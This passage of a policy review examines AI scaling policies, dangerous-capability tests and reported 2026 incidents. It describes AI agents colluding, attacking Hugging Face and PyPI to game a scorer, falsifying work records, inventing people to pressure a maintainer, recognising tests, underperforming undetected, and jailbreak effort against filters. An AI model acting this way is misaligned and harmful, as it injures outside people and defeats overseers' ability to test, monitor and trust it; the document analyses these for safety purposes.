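| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The result is evidence against the large effect that forecasters expected, but it cannot rule out a smaller one. So few people finished that chance could easily hide a difference. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, which would raise the share who finished from about 7% to 12%. The statistical range for the main result extends from a success rate one quarter as high with AI to one 2.6 times as high.

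The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. They also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

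Records of participants' activity help explain the modest effect. AI gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembly, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A low score may therefore reflect poor use of the models as well as the models' limits.

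Tests done entirely on a computer gave a different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some with time limits of up to 13 hours, and found that AI helped substantially. The two results are compatible if physical skill is the main obstacle. A developer that relied only on the computer tests would probably overestimate how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory.

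The trial also covered only part of the threat. Participants did not have to get materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so the real task would be harder. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. Experts can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so the trial's findings may not apply to them. But a trial with experts would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

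The models tested were out of date when the results came out on 18 February 2026. The trial had begun with Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic's best public model was by then Claude Opus 4.6. Six days later, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. One of the trial's senior researchers noted in METR's account that four new frontier models had appeared during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

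Time was a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year of focused work, but its $1.9 million cost was less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of written biology questions. METR proposed running such trials about twice a year to check whether quick tests were still a good guide, and using the quick tests for each new model in between. This would work if a company could tighten a model's safeguards after release, but not if anyone could download the model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies.

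The trial was still useful because it led several forecasters to lower their estimates of the risk and gave later studies a baseline for what beginners can do without AI. A trial every six months could show whether the danger was growing, but a company could not use it to decide whether to release a particular model next week.

### Hacking and Claude Mythos Preview

Testers can measure hacking ability more directly. They can give a model a copy of some software and see whether it breaks in, without recruiting beginners or harming anyone. In the spring of 2026, such tests showed that Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous before Anthropic had offered it to the public, and the company limited access to selected partners.

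AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences, because the simulation had no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms.

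Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, when some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. It distinguished finding a flaw in software from building an exploit, which is a working way to use the flaw. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could often build exploits that let an attacker run any code, which earlier models had rarely managed.

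The evidence of a jump in finding flaws was weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so much of the increase could have come from people searching harder. Earlier models were already good at this work. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms when maintainers tried it on curl, a heavily checked piece of software that many other programs use. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

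Mythos Preview shows that tests can reveal a dangerous ability before general release, even when progress is faster than expected. It also shows how much a trend can overstate the warning time. A developer that had relied on the trend for a year's warning would have had about five months left after a seven-month jump, and none at the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

The tests worked because Anthropic's staff looked for hacking ability and took the results seriously. The company's formal thresholds did not produce the warning, and no if-then commitment specified how staff should respond. According to GovAI, Anthropic's earlier policy had listed hacking only as an ability it was still assessing, and version 3.0 removed the references to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview stated that the scaling policy did not require the company to withhold the model.

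### Use inside the company

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February 2026, the same day it published version 3.0 of its policy. It announced the model on 7 April, so its staff had access for six weeks before the public knew about it.

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before allowing widespread use by staff. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's systems. A day is a short time to find rare problems, and the review could not remove the risk that someone would steal the model.

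Staff also gave the model more freedom as they came to trust it. A passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes broad use within Anthropic, often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had. On rare occasions the model took reckless actions to finish a difficult task. An if-then commitment that applies only at public release would not have covered this internal use.

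Anthropic's newer policy partly addresses this by making internal use more visible. The company must publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, and GovAI noted that these reports include internal models that pose significantly greater risks than public ones. But six weeks of internal use can begin and end between two reports, so outsiders may learn about a danger only after staff have been exposed to it.

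### Whether one threshold can be both early and convincing

The biology case supports Karnofsky's admission that no single threshold could be both early enough to prevent significant risk and late enough to persuade others. Anthropic added safeguards when it could no longer show that Opus 4 was safe, but nine months later it still lacked convincing evidence of danger.

The gap was much narrower for hacking. A working exploit is evidence that other experts can check, and researchers can safely produce one by having a model break into a copy of a web browser. AISI confirmed a large improvement within weeks of the announcement. Some people still doubted the danger, partly because the older tests were saturated, but newer tests settled much of that dispute by June. Karnofsky's point therefore applies most strongly to dangers that nobody can safely demonstrate, such as a beginner building a biological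 weapon with a model's help.

A company can set separate thresholds for different decisions. METR recommended one for when to start developing safeguards and another for when they must work reliably. Evidence too weak to convince a government can still justify starting work on safeguards.

Dangerous capabilities may be harder to detect in time in AI research than in biology. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress into one, and by the time anyone could measure that directly, the acceleration would already be under way. With Mythos Preview, capabilities improved faster than the company's earlier trend. Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research and judged the model below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any previous model.

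## Will misaligned behaviour show itself before a catastrophe?

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability if they can get it to do its best. Its disposition, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice, is harder to test. A model that would misbehave when unsupervised may behave perfectly if it can tell from the task that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness", and testers can't overcome it by drawing out more of the model's skill alone.

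Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would do serious harm if it had the opportunity. A safe model always passes the developer's test, and a dangerous one passes with probability *q*, perhaps because it recognises the test. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8).

If *q* is 10%, a pass lowers the risk from 20% to about 2%. If *q* is 50%, the risk falls only to 11%, and if *q* is 90%, it is still 18%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. Nobody knows *q*, and it may rise as models become more capable.

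A failed test can also overstate the danger, because a model that correctly concludes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in reality. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI, therefore distinguishes this kind of awareness from a model's realisation that someone is testing its alignment, which may make a test understate the danger.

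### Why moderates expect a warning

Moderates expect AI systems to misbehave in small ways before any system can cause a catastrophe. People often call such an event a warning shot, or warning incident. It is serious enough to reveal a danger but limited enough for people to recover and learn from it. The expectation depends on four premises:

1. Models will develop bad tendencies before they become good at hiding them.
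2. Some of the many copies in use will act on those tendencies too early to succeed.
3. People will notice, and will understand what they are seeing.
4. Small failures will have the same causes as large ones, so fixing the first will help to prevent the second.

The second premise is stronger than it may look, because rare misbehaviour is much more likely to appear in use than in a test. Suppose a model does something harmful in one run out of 10,000. A developer that runs 300 tests has only a 3% chance of seeing it, but if staff and customers run the model a million times, they can expect about 100 cases. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only while Anthropic was monitoring internal use, after the model's 24-hour alignment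 review.

But the calculation assumes that the runs are independent. All copies of a model share the same weights. If they share a tendency to behave well until they have a real chance of success, a million uneventful runs are little evidence of how they will behave once they have that chance.

### Why pessimists expect the signs to disappear

Pessimists can accept that early models will misbehave visibly, but they worry about how developers will respond. A developer that finds bad behaviour trains the model until the behaviour stops. This training only covers situations the developer can create, so the underlying cause may remain. As models improve, they also get better at telling those situations from real ones. Test results then improve while the danger grows, so the conditional rule allows more scaling, and the first unmistakable failure comes when nobody can stop it.

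Soon after METR published its outline of scaling policies in 2023, a critic objected that such policies would push developers to make AI seem less dangerous until it was so powerful, or so widespread, that a takeover would be easy. The critic expected developers to choose some measures of misalignment, train their models to score well on them, and mistake good scores for alignment. The critic thought a policy needed a threshold that nobody could game and that would almost completely stop development, and saw none in the outline.

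One supporter replied that testers should be able to find thresholds that were hard to game and still below the level of danger. Another was 95% confident that testers could avoid the problem by testing abilities instead of alignment, since a model trained to predict text would have great difficulty deliberately hiding its abilities. That claim was about the training methods of the time. Developers now also train frontier models heavily by rewarding success at long tasks, which creates a stronger incentive for a model to take account of how it will be scored.

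Another participant pointed out that the pessimistic argument doesn't require deception. A model might follow a harmless rule of thumb while it has few resources and pursue something different once it has many. If training never gives it many resources, it will pass every test without hiding anything. On this view, a commitment that takes effect only when someone notices a risk is inadequate, because tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

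The two sides disagree most about the fourth premise. Training against each small failure makes later models safer if it removes the cause, but if it removes only the symptom, developers have fewer signs of the remaining problem.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR judge that the OpenAI model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming in its 2025 tests. The review also found many cases of cheating. A similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra would be less reassuring, because that model can underperform undetected when told to.

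UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research, another kind of misalignment, by using them as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they found no confirmed sabotage by the four frontier models tested. UK AISI cautioned that sophisticated models might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

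Later figures show that awareness of being tested varies widely between models. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through simulated hacking exercises and read their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for each of the others. AISI left Astra out of some other experiments because it could not trust conclusions drawn from a model that so often recognised the simulation.

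Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have suggested the answer, so the true rate during the task could be between the two figures or outside them. But a tester who relied on written reasoning alone could easily have concluded that the model's awareness of being tested was not a problem.

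### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from two companies attacked real people and organisations. These incidents were an unplanned test of the moderates' premises.

On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the hacking test, and some of them got tasks they could not complete as intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. They also tried to falsify the records of their own work, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

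OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The attack started on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended the next day. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, and METR published its findings on 26 August.

Testing before release would not have helped much, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. There had been lesser warning signs. METR mentions earlier incidents during training, though OpenAI excluded them from the scope of the investigation. Outsiders also knew of many cases of AI cheating on tests, but these typically involved a single agent editing a test or looking up an answer.

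Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had expected something closer to those cases. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) called the incident a major warning shot and judged it more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is one person's intuition, and there is no agreed way to measure such a distance. Cotra's narrower point, which is easier to assess, is that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Agents of similar ability that did try to hide might have left much less evidence, so the next warning may not be as clear.

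There are also gaps in what the public knows. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model, and needed AI to read most of the records. One of the models they used had played a minor part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR noted where it thought the removals mattered. A reader commenting on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that the terms did not let the investigators ask whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, which may be the most important question for deciding how worried to be.

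### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. In August, while preparing records for METR, it found a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

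In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon its task but still broke into outside systems.

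The research model's restraint is not very reassuring, because the model usually carried on with the attack when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the record.

Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. But it had seen milder versions of the same faults: Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords to finish a task. Anthropic had also described simulated cases in which models blackmailed a user or secretly changed code, and had called further simulated failures early warning signs. Its tests had shown what kind of misbehaviour to expect, but not how serious it would be or where it would happen.

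Both companies' first explanations of their incidents needed correction. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated the early account that OpenAI's agents had broken in to steal answers to the test. METR found that most were after something else, since they already had a way to work out the answers. Anthropic's July report described its cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that their targets were simulated. By September, the company had concluded that the models were interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. The moderates' third premise requires people to understand a warning as well as notice it, and understanding these incidents took weeks of further work.

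### The British incident and the study of Mythos 5

AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, while testing the hacking ability of seven models with internet access on and the developers' filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs. In the most serious one, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer, a real person, to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

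General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the test itself. UK AISI wrote in its *Incident Report* that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent or severity.

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues tried to find out why the attack had happened. They returned Mythos 5 to a point just before it, this time in a simulation, and added information to the model's notes suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With 16 such additions, the model usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

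Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. So a developer can't find out how a model will behave by asking it what would be right. The researchers suspected that alignment training had carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't check this without more information about the training.

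Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated, and did so more often than any other model. All of the clearly invalid reasons favoured continuing the task. They call this motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive was simply to finish the task. They recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as fake, since some models make the same claim in real use.

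None of the incidents resembles the pessimists' worst case, in which a patient system conceals its aims from its developers. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks in its four cases, and the Hugging Face agents were trying to get a passing score. The earlier tests for sabotage of safety research were designed to detect a different fault from the one in these incidents. But a rule based on a model's goals would have missed the danger in these incidents, because an agent trying only to finish its task can still do serious harm.

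### Better behaviour or better recognition

Newer models did better on tests based on these incidents. AISI built 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic built its own version and counted a wider range of severe acts, including faking an identity and deceiving a person.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Committed any severely harmful act (Anthropic) |
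|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

The improvement after Mythos 5 could mean that Anthropic's training worked. It could also mean that the newer Claude models behaved better because they recognised the tests, as the pessimists predicted. The newer models were much better at recognising an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently separate the two explanations.

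A rough calculation helps a little. Suppose Opus 5 never attacked when it recognised AISI's test, and otherwise behaved exactly like Mythos 5. It would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to bring the attack rate down from 60% to 1%. That is a high rate, but not impossible for a model that doesn't write down everything that affects its behaviour. Under the same assumptions, it would have to recognise Anthropic's test in only about 62% of runs.

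Anthropic also has evidence that depends less on simulations. It restarted several models from the record of the real PyPI attack, at the point where Mythos 5 had settled on its plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of these replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But in replays from the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never held back. Each replay covered only one step and began with another model's actions, so the results show only a limited amount about what the newer models would do from the start. Some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody yet knows how much.

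Some evidence suggests that developers can find and remove the causes of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight ordinary models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding cheating in training makes such attacks more likely, and that removing those rewards would help. But Anthropic did not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

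The gap between the two columns in the table makes it hard to set a threshold. Mythos 5.1 looks almost harmless on AISI's test. On Anthropic's, it misbehaves severely in a third of runs, partly because the definition is broader and partly because an AI running the test tries to provoke bad behaviour. If scaling were allowed only below a 5% failure rate, the model would pass on AISI's test and fail on Anthropic's.

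### Noticing a warning and acting on it

A warning helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Four days later, AISI's agents began their own attacks through an open internet connection. The institute had accepted the risk of such a connection for earlier, weaker models, and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as their abilities grew. It had been measuring that growth since 2023, so it did not lack information.

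People did act after the summer's incidents. AISI tightened internet access and began building live monitoring, Anthropic added the missing scenarios to its tests, and OpenAI temporarily paused training. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international way to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. METR, which had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies, asked companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones.

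No published commitment had specified in advance what response an incident like this should trigger. The companies' thresholds were mostly about models' abilities, so people had to decide how serious the warning was after the incident, when the companies involved had the most reason to play it down.

Under one proposed remedy, a retroactive if-then commitment, developers would imagine the rule they would have written in about 2020 and then follow it. A cautious person then might well have promised to pause if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things, or come close. Nobody knows which protections would be enough, so under the proposal developers would halt until safety researchers at least agree on what is needed and developers have put it in place.

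This is a useful check on people's tendency to get used to each new failure. Someone who would have found the Hugging Face attack alarming in 2020 should have a reason for finding it less alarming now. They may have a good one. In 2020 they might have expected deception to appear only in systems close to taking over, but it appeared in models that people could still switch off and study. It is also easy, with hindsight, to choose the imaginary promises that would require a pause today and forget those that would not. If researchers never agreed on the protections, the pause would never end.

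The proposer partly answers this by arguing that developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof. That is reasonable for someone who thinks the next failure could be irreversible. But it abandons the compromise that made conditional rules attractive in 2023, because people who expected the tests to find nothing never agreed to stop on suspicion alone. A commitment written now could at least avoid the argument over hindsight by naming the kinds of incident that would require a halt and who would decide when the halt ends.

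## Voluntary commitments as a way to keep developers engaged

A voluntary commitment can't force an unwilling developer to stop, because a company can change its own rules. Supporters of the 2023 program instead hoped such commitments would lead developers to put money and staff into safeguards before any law required it, and to help work out what a good law should contain.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky listed three goals he had in 2023: pressure inside companies, practice for regulation, and shared knowledge of the risks. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy its policy.

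| Mechanism | How it should reduce risk | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal pressure | A public goal leads staff across the company to treat a safeguard as a requirement | A demanding but achievable goal, and managers who mind missing it |
| Imitation | Rivals adopt similar policies and safeguards | Safeguards that rivals can afford, and outsiders who can tell good ones from bad |
| Practice for regulation | Companies try out methods that governments can later require | Governments willing to turn those methods into law |
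| Shared knowledge | Test results tied to thresholds persuade others that a danger is real | Results clear enough to convince people outside the company |

Karnofsky argues that none of his three goals requires a promise that companies can't back out of. He expects a company to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has publicly linked to safety, and he thinks a common practice can influence a law even if each company is free to drop it.

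He has a stake in the answer. He is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company full time in January 2025, and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy, which removed the commitment to pause. He also saw the policy's effects from inside the company, and much of the evidence about them comes from him.

### Pressure inside the company

The best example is Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological and chemical weapons. Its researchers developed the underlying method, Constitutional Classifiers, largely because the company's scaling policy required models to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

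Besides building the filters, engineers had to fit them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with complaints from customers whose legitimate work the filters blocked, and decide who should get an exemption. Partner companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without something like the policy, only some of them would have made the filters a priority, and the protection would have been weak.

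When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it published a report explaining why it thought they met its standard. Publishing this reasoning added some pressure. When staff later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often told them that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

It is less certain how much this reduced the risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong and has criticised scaling policies since 2023, estimated that anyone could get a model to answer a particular forbidden question with about ten hours' work. Ten hours would barely delay a group working for months on a weapon.

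Other participants in the discussion pointed out that Habryka's example concerned a chemical weapon, while a footnote to Anthropic's announcement had limited its claim to biological ones. A member of the team behind the example said that it later got past the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and that the flaw was fixed after the team reported it. Another participant noted that an attacker has to send many requests while searching for a jailbreak, which gives the company a chance to notice. The filters probably stop casual misuse and make a serious attempt riskier, but 40 hours is not much work for a determined group.

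The policy's effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic expanded its security work and put much effort into limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held its models' weights. Karnofsky worries that this effort displaced many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats.

Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping technically skilled employees who already had authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't require protection against such employees, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without the data limits. So the goal was either unachievable in time or too easy to create much pressure.

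In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher doubted that this was a small change, because the company had not explained the phrase or disclosed how many employees could get such access. One reader of that discussion had already assumed that if a policy ever interfered with a release, the company would revise the policy or the tests.

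Pressure faded further when Anthropic began preparing for ASL-4. Staff generally understood that level to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in about two years without a pause or something close to one. The options seemed to be attempting measures that were unlikely to succeed or improving gradually and hoping the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner gets a better time by aiming for a personal best than for the world record.

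Version 3.0 follows this advice. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding goals and grades its own progress. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report them. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to keep staff working toward such goals, though he isn't sure. Even if these pressures work, a goal chosen because the company can reach it may fall well short of what the danger requires.

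### Imitation between companies

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also added filters to block help with biological weapons. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's influence but does not show that its example was the cause. By late October 2023, about six weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect, OpenAI was already using its own name for a similar policy it was planning.

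Companies can also copy the structure of a policy without making theirs as strict. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* welcomed the first version of OpenAI's framework in 2023, but an edit the next day warned that a system "could very plausibly kill everyone" without reaching the Critical level in any category.

Governments encouraged companies to imitate one another's safety frameworks at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company set its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different levels of risk.

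In December 2024, two months before the deadline, Karnofsky wrote that many companies had not released any if-then commitments, and that those with policies had published few updates. METR's *Published company policies* collects the documents so that people can compare and criticise them. METR warns that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it. It also offers draft frameworks, including one for companies not yet at the frontier.

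Karnofsky no longer puts much faith in companies competing over the wording of their policies. He now expects committed employees at some companies to develop good practices and other companies to copy them. Imitation would then depend less on promises and more on outsiders who can examine what each company does.

One unfinished part of Anthropic's first policy shows how hard it can be to judge whether a company has kept its word. In October 2023, Habryka and Greenblatt discussed the policy in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, and both called its undefined ASL-4 an "IOU". Habryka thought the most important decisions depended on it. Greenblatt gave a 60% chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, if no model reached ASL-3 in that time. Habryka roughly agreed, and thought it would be very bad if Anthropic didn't, because the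 policy would by then have won the company support for something it never produced.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 after 19 months, so the forecast's exact condition was not met. By then the company had named some of the abilities that would call for stronger protection, but in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined". This evidence covers only one company, which reveals more about its policy than most, and it can't show how well the other signatories of the Seoul commitments have kept them.

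### Practice for regulation

Companies can experiment with rules more easily than governments. Karnofsky pointed out that a company can publish a rough policy and revise it many times, while every change to a law means another political fight. An agency is also hard to abolish or weaken once it has powers. He suggested that governments could require companies to publish risk-management practices and submit to outside audits, but leave the details to the companies while the methods were immature.

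Karnofsky had hoped that governments would treat company policies as a floor for regulation if political will was strong. If it was weak, he thought the policies might be the best protection available. Governments have since passed laws that partly fit this hope, because they require developers to have and publish frameworks. But according to Karnofsky, no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions.

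His explanation is that officials care very much about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, and companies have shown this for the practices they already follow. But this also gives the companies considerable influence over the law. If officials will require only what developers already do, a safeguard that every developer finds too expensive will never become compulsory.

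Akash Wasil raised a similar concern in 2023. He thought people had good reason to be suspicious when companies proposed, in effect, "Let us keep scaling, and trust us", though he wasn't convinced that supporters of scaling policies meant to weaken the public debate. He also thought supporters were underestimating how far the range of politically acceptable ideas could shift.

Evan Hubinger, who had defended the policies as "pauses done right", said in 2026 that people should give less weight to his original argument for them. The argument depended heavily on the policies becoming regulation, which he thought had become extremely unlikely.

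### Shared knowledge of the risk

Anthropic expected that reaching its thresholds would give it clear evidence of danger to show other companies and governments. It concluded in 2026 that this had mostly failed, because results in the "zone of ambiguity" gave it only a weak case.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic had hardly tried to secure agreement. The commenter thought models were only just becoming dangerous enough to make agreement realistic. Anthropic could then, in the commenter's view, have announced that its commitments were starting to apply, that nobody could tell whether the models were safe, and that it wanted government help or an agreement between laboratories. The commenter did not expect consensus without a public step that involved more sacrifice.

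Karnofsky thought that a pause by Anthropic alone, on ambiguous evidence, would look like a false alarm. This is a reasonable objection to a pause but a weaker one to an announcement, because Anthropic could have campaigned loudly about its uncertainty while continuing to work. The company did explain publicly why it had activated ASL-3, but a report for people who already follow the subject is a much smaller effort than the commenter wanted.

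Another commenter said that people had warned Anthropic about its vague thresholds from the start. When someone asked for examples, the commenter could not recall a specific public warning, but argued that the people building a dangerous technology are responsible for finding clear criteria. Even if they are, that does not show that anyone in 2023 had better thresholds to offer.

### Risk reduction and business cost

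Karnofsky wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", though he doesn't value business goals for their own sake. He gives three reasons to think very burdensome requirements can make the world less safe: they take up the time of the employees who care most about safety, they tempt staff to follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose, and they can turn people against safety measures in general. Rivals are also less likely to copy a burdensome practice.

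Karnofsky's principle ranks possible measures but doesn't determine how much a company should spend on them. Suppose filters would cut a risk by 2 percentage points and cost 2 units, better security would cut it by 3 points and cost 6, and a long halt would cut it by 12 points and cost 40. The filters give the most reduction per unit and the halt gives the least. A company willing to spend 10 units would follow the principle by choosing the filters and the security, which would remove 5 points of risk, and it would never halt. A company willing to spend 50 would also follow the principle by doing all three, which would remove 17 points.

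Under a voluntary policy, the company therefore decides how much to sacrifice for safety. Karnofsky accepts that much larger sacrifices might make sense if there were strong political support for treating AI like nuclear power. Without that support, he thinks a company that gave almost no weight to business needs would stop being competitive, and its practices would not suit other companies. Critics see leaving this decision to companies as the main weakness of engagement, because the companies profit from continuing.

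### What "responsible" implies

Some people who liked the idea of conditional rules disliked the name "responsible scaling policy". In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka argued that it suggests three doubtful things: that the speed of scaling is what matters most for safety, that responsible scaling is possible, and that an AI company should normally keep scaling. He expected most people to hear only that the companies were being responsible.

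He suggested the name "conditional pause commitments" instead. A company would state when it would stop and when it would start again, and others could criticise those conditions. Greenblatt also preferred this name, although he thought it left out the safeguards that would let a company continue, and he was less worried about names in general. Defenders of the original name answered that a distinctive name at least helps people tell this kind of policy from better ones that may replace it.

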